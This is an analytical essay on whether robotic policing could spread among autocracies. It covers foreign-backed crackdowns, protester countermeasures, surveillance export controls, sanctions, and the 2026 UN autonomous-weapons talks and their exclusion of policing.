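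Repression abroad seems to frighten people less. In June 1989 East Germany's parliament endorsed the Chinese army's crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, but people still marched in Leipzig that October. After a Russian-led alliance sent troops to Kazakhstan, Vladimir Putin said the alliance would not allow "color revolutions", popular uprisings like those that had toppled several post-Soviet governments, according to a headline in The Moscow Times' *Russia-Led Troops to Begin Leaving Kazakhstan in 2 Days* (2022). Four months later people protested in the east of Tajikistan, a member of the alliance, and Tajik forces killed dozens of them.

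These cases cannot show how many other people stayed at home. The East Germans could also hope that their soldiers would hesitate, and the soldiers did. That hope would be weaker if a neighbouring country's robots had cleared a square without hesitating. Some opponents might then turn to strikes or sabotage instead of giving up.

### What would slow the spread?

Many rulers are reluctant to depend on another state. In *Military Intervention as a Spectacle?*, Libman and Davidzon (2023) write that autocracies mistrust one another and usually prefer to limit foreign help to words of support. Anceschi (2022) wrote during the crisis in Kazakhstan that the Russian-led troops had linked Tokayev's political future to Putin's. Later events mostly contradicted this. Tokayev refused to recognise the breakaway regions of Donetsk and Luhansk in Ukraine, and in 2023 his government began monitoring goods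 to stop some of them from reaching Russia. But the troops had left within two weeks. A force of robots would need its supplier's parts and software for years, so a client would find it much harder to act independently.

A public failure by the first adopter would also discourage buyers. Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020, in which it used Turkish TB2 drones, helped the manufacturer win customers in more than 30 countries. Robots that killed the ruler's own supporters or obeyed a hacker would presumably have the opposite effect. However, governments can hide some failures, and a foreign ruler might think his own police would use the robots more competently.

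Protesters can use technology too. In 2019, protesters in Santiago, Chile, appeared to bring down a police drone by pointing dozens of lasers at it. In Belarus, activists used software to identify masked riot police, and hackers later broke into police databases. Being identified frightens enforcers who have neighbours and families. It would not deter a robot, but it might deter the robot's operators. Anastasopoulos and Lian also think democracy movements could exploit the errors of automated surveillance.

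Such advantages may not last, because governments can usually buy more of whatever works. Rebels in Myanmar used cheap commercial drones very effectively against the army in 2023, and the army then built up its own drone units and jammers.

### Export controls and sanctions

Democracies control some surveillance exports, but the rules are poorly suited to police machines. The main international agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers products such as phone interception equipment and tools for delivering spyware, but generally not street cameras or face recognition. Its 42 members apply the controls through their own laws. They decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block changes. China does not belong to the arrangement.

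European Union law goes further. Since 2021, exporters have needed a licence for unlisted surveillance products if the authorities warn them that a buyer may use the products for internal repression. But the rule applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it usually wouldn't cover a camera in plain view on a lamp post. The United States blacklists particular companies, and in July 2024 it proposed controls on face recognition systems designed to scan crowds. However, its July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates relaxed export controls.

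Even strict Western controls would not stop China from selling its own machines. The controls might delay some of these machines, for example if Germany and Japan refused to sell precision ball screws to manufacturers that supply riot police. But the same screws go into factory robots, and a ban would give Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own.

Another option is to punish companies after abuses occur. Deibert (2026), in *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that investigations by his group, the Citizen Lab, had helped trigger lawsuits and sanctions. The group had exposed abuses of spyware made by the Israeli company NSO, which the United States blacklisted in 2021. European Liberal Forum's *A New Age of Espionage and Intimidation* (2026) calls the EU's response to cross-border digital repression fragmented and reactive, and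 proposes penalties for states and companies that enable such repression. Penalties work best against companies that want Western customers or investors, and many makers of police robots may need neither.

### Do the UN talks on autonomous weapons cover the police?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without binding rules (Foulkes, 2026, *Killer robots*) or a decision to negotiate them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had supported talks on a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions require consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Delegates replaced it with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to prohibitions. They agreed to elaborate "an instrument" but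 left its legal status open.

A binding protocol might still not have covered the police. The convention's amended Article 1, in the text on the Austrian Parliament's website, covers wars between states and civil wars but excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A new protocol could set a wider scope, but the talks have concentrated on armed conflict. Rules for warfare and policing can differ widely. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it.

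Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers law enforcement and bans autonomous weapons that target people. It counts at least 129 countries in favour of a binding treaty of some kind. Supporters could write one outside the convention and adopt it by vote, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. Russia and the United States could not veto it, but they could refuse to join, as both did with the landmine treaty.

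Such a treaty would also have a gap that suits autocrats. Human Rights Watch defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human approval, so the definition excludes a drone whose operator chooses each target. Existing human rights standards on police use of force apply whether an officer fires a weapon in person or remotely, but dictators often ignore them.

Democracies could threaten drone operators, engineers and repair crews with travel bans and the loss of foreign work, much as the risk to their UN peacekeeping jobs made Bangladeshi officers cautious. Nobody has tried this against the staff of an automated police force. Governments would need to learn the staff's names, which would be harder than identifying soldiers who can be photographed in the street.
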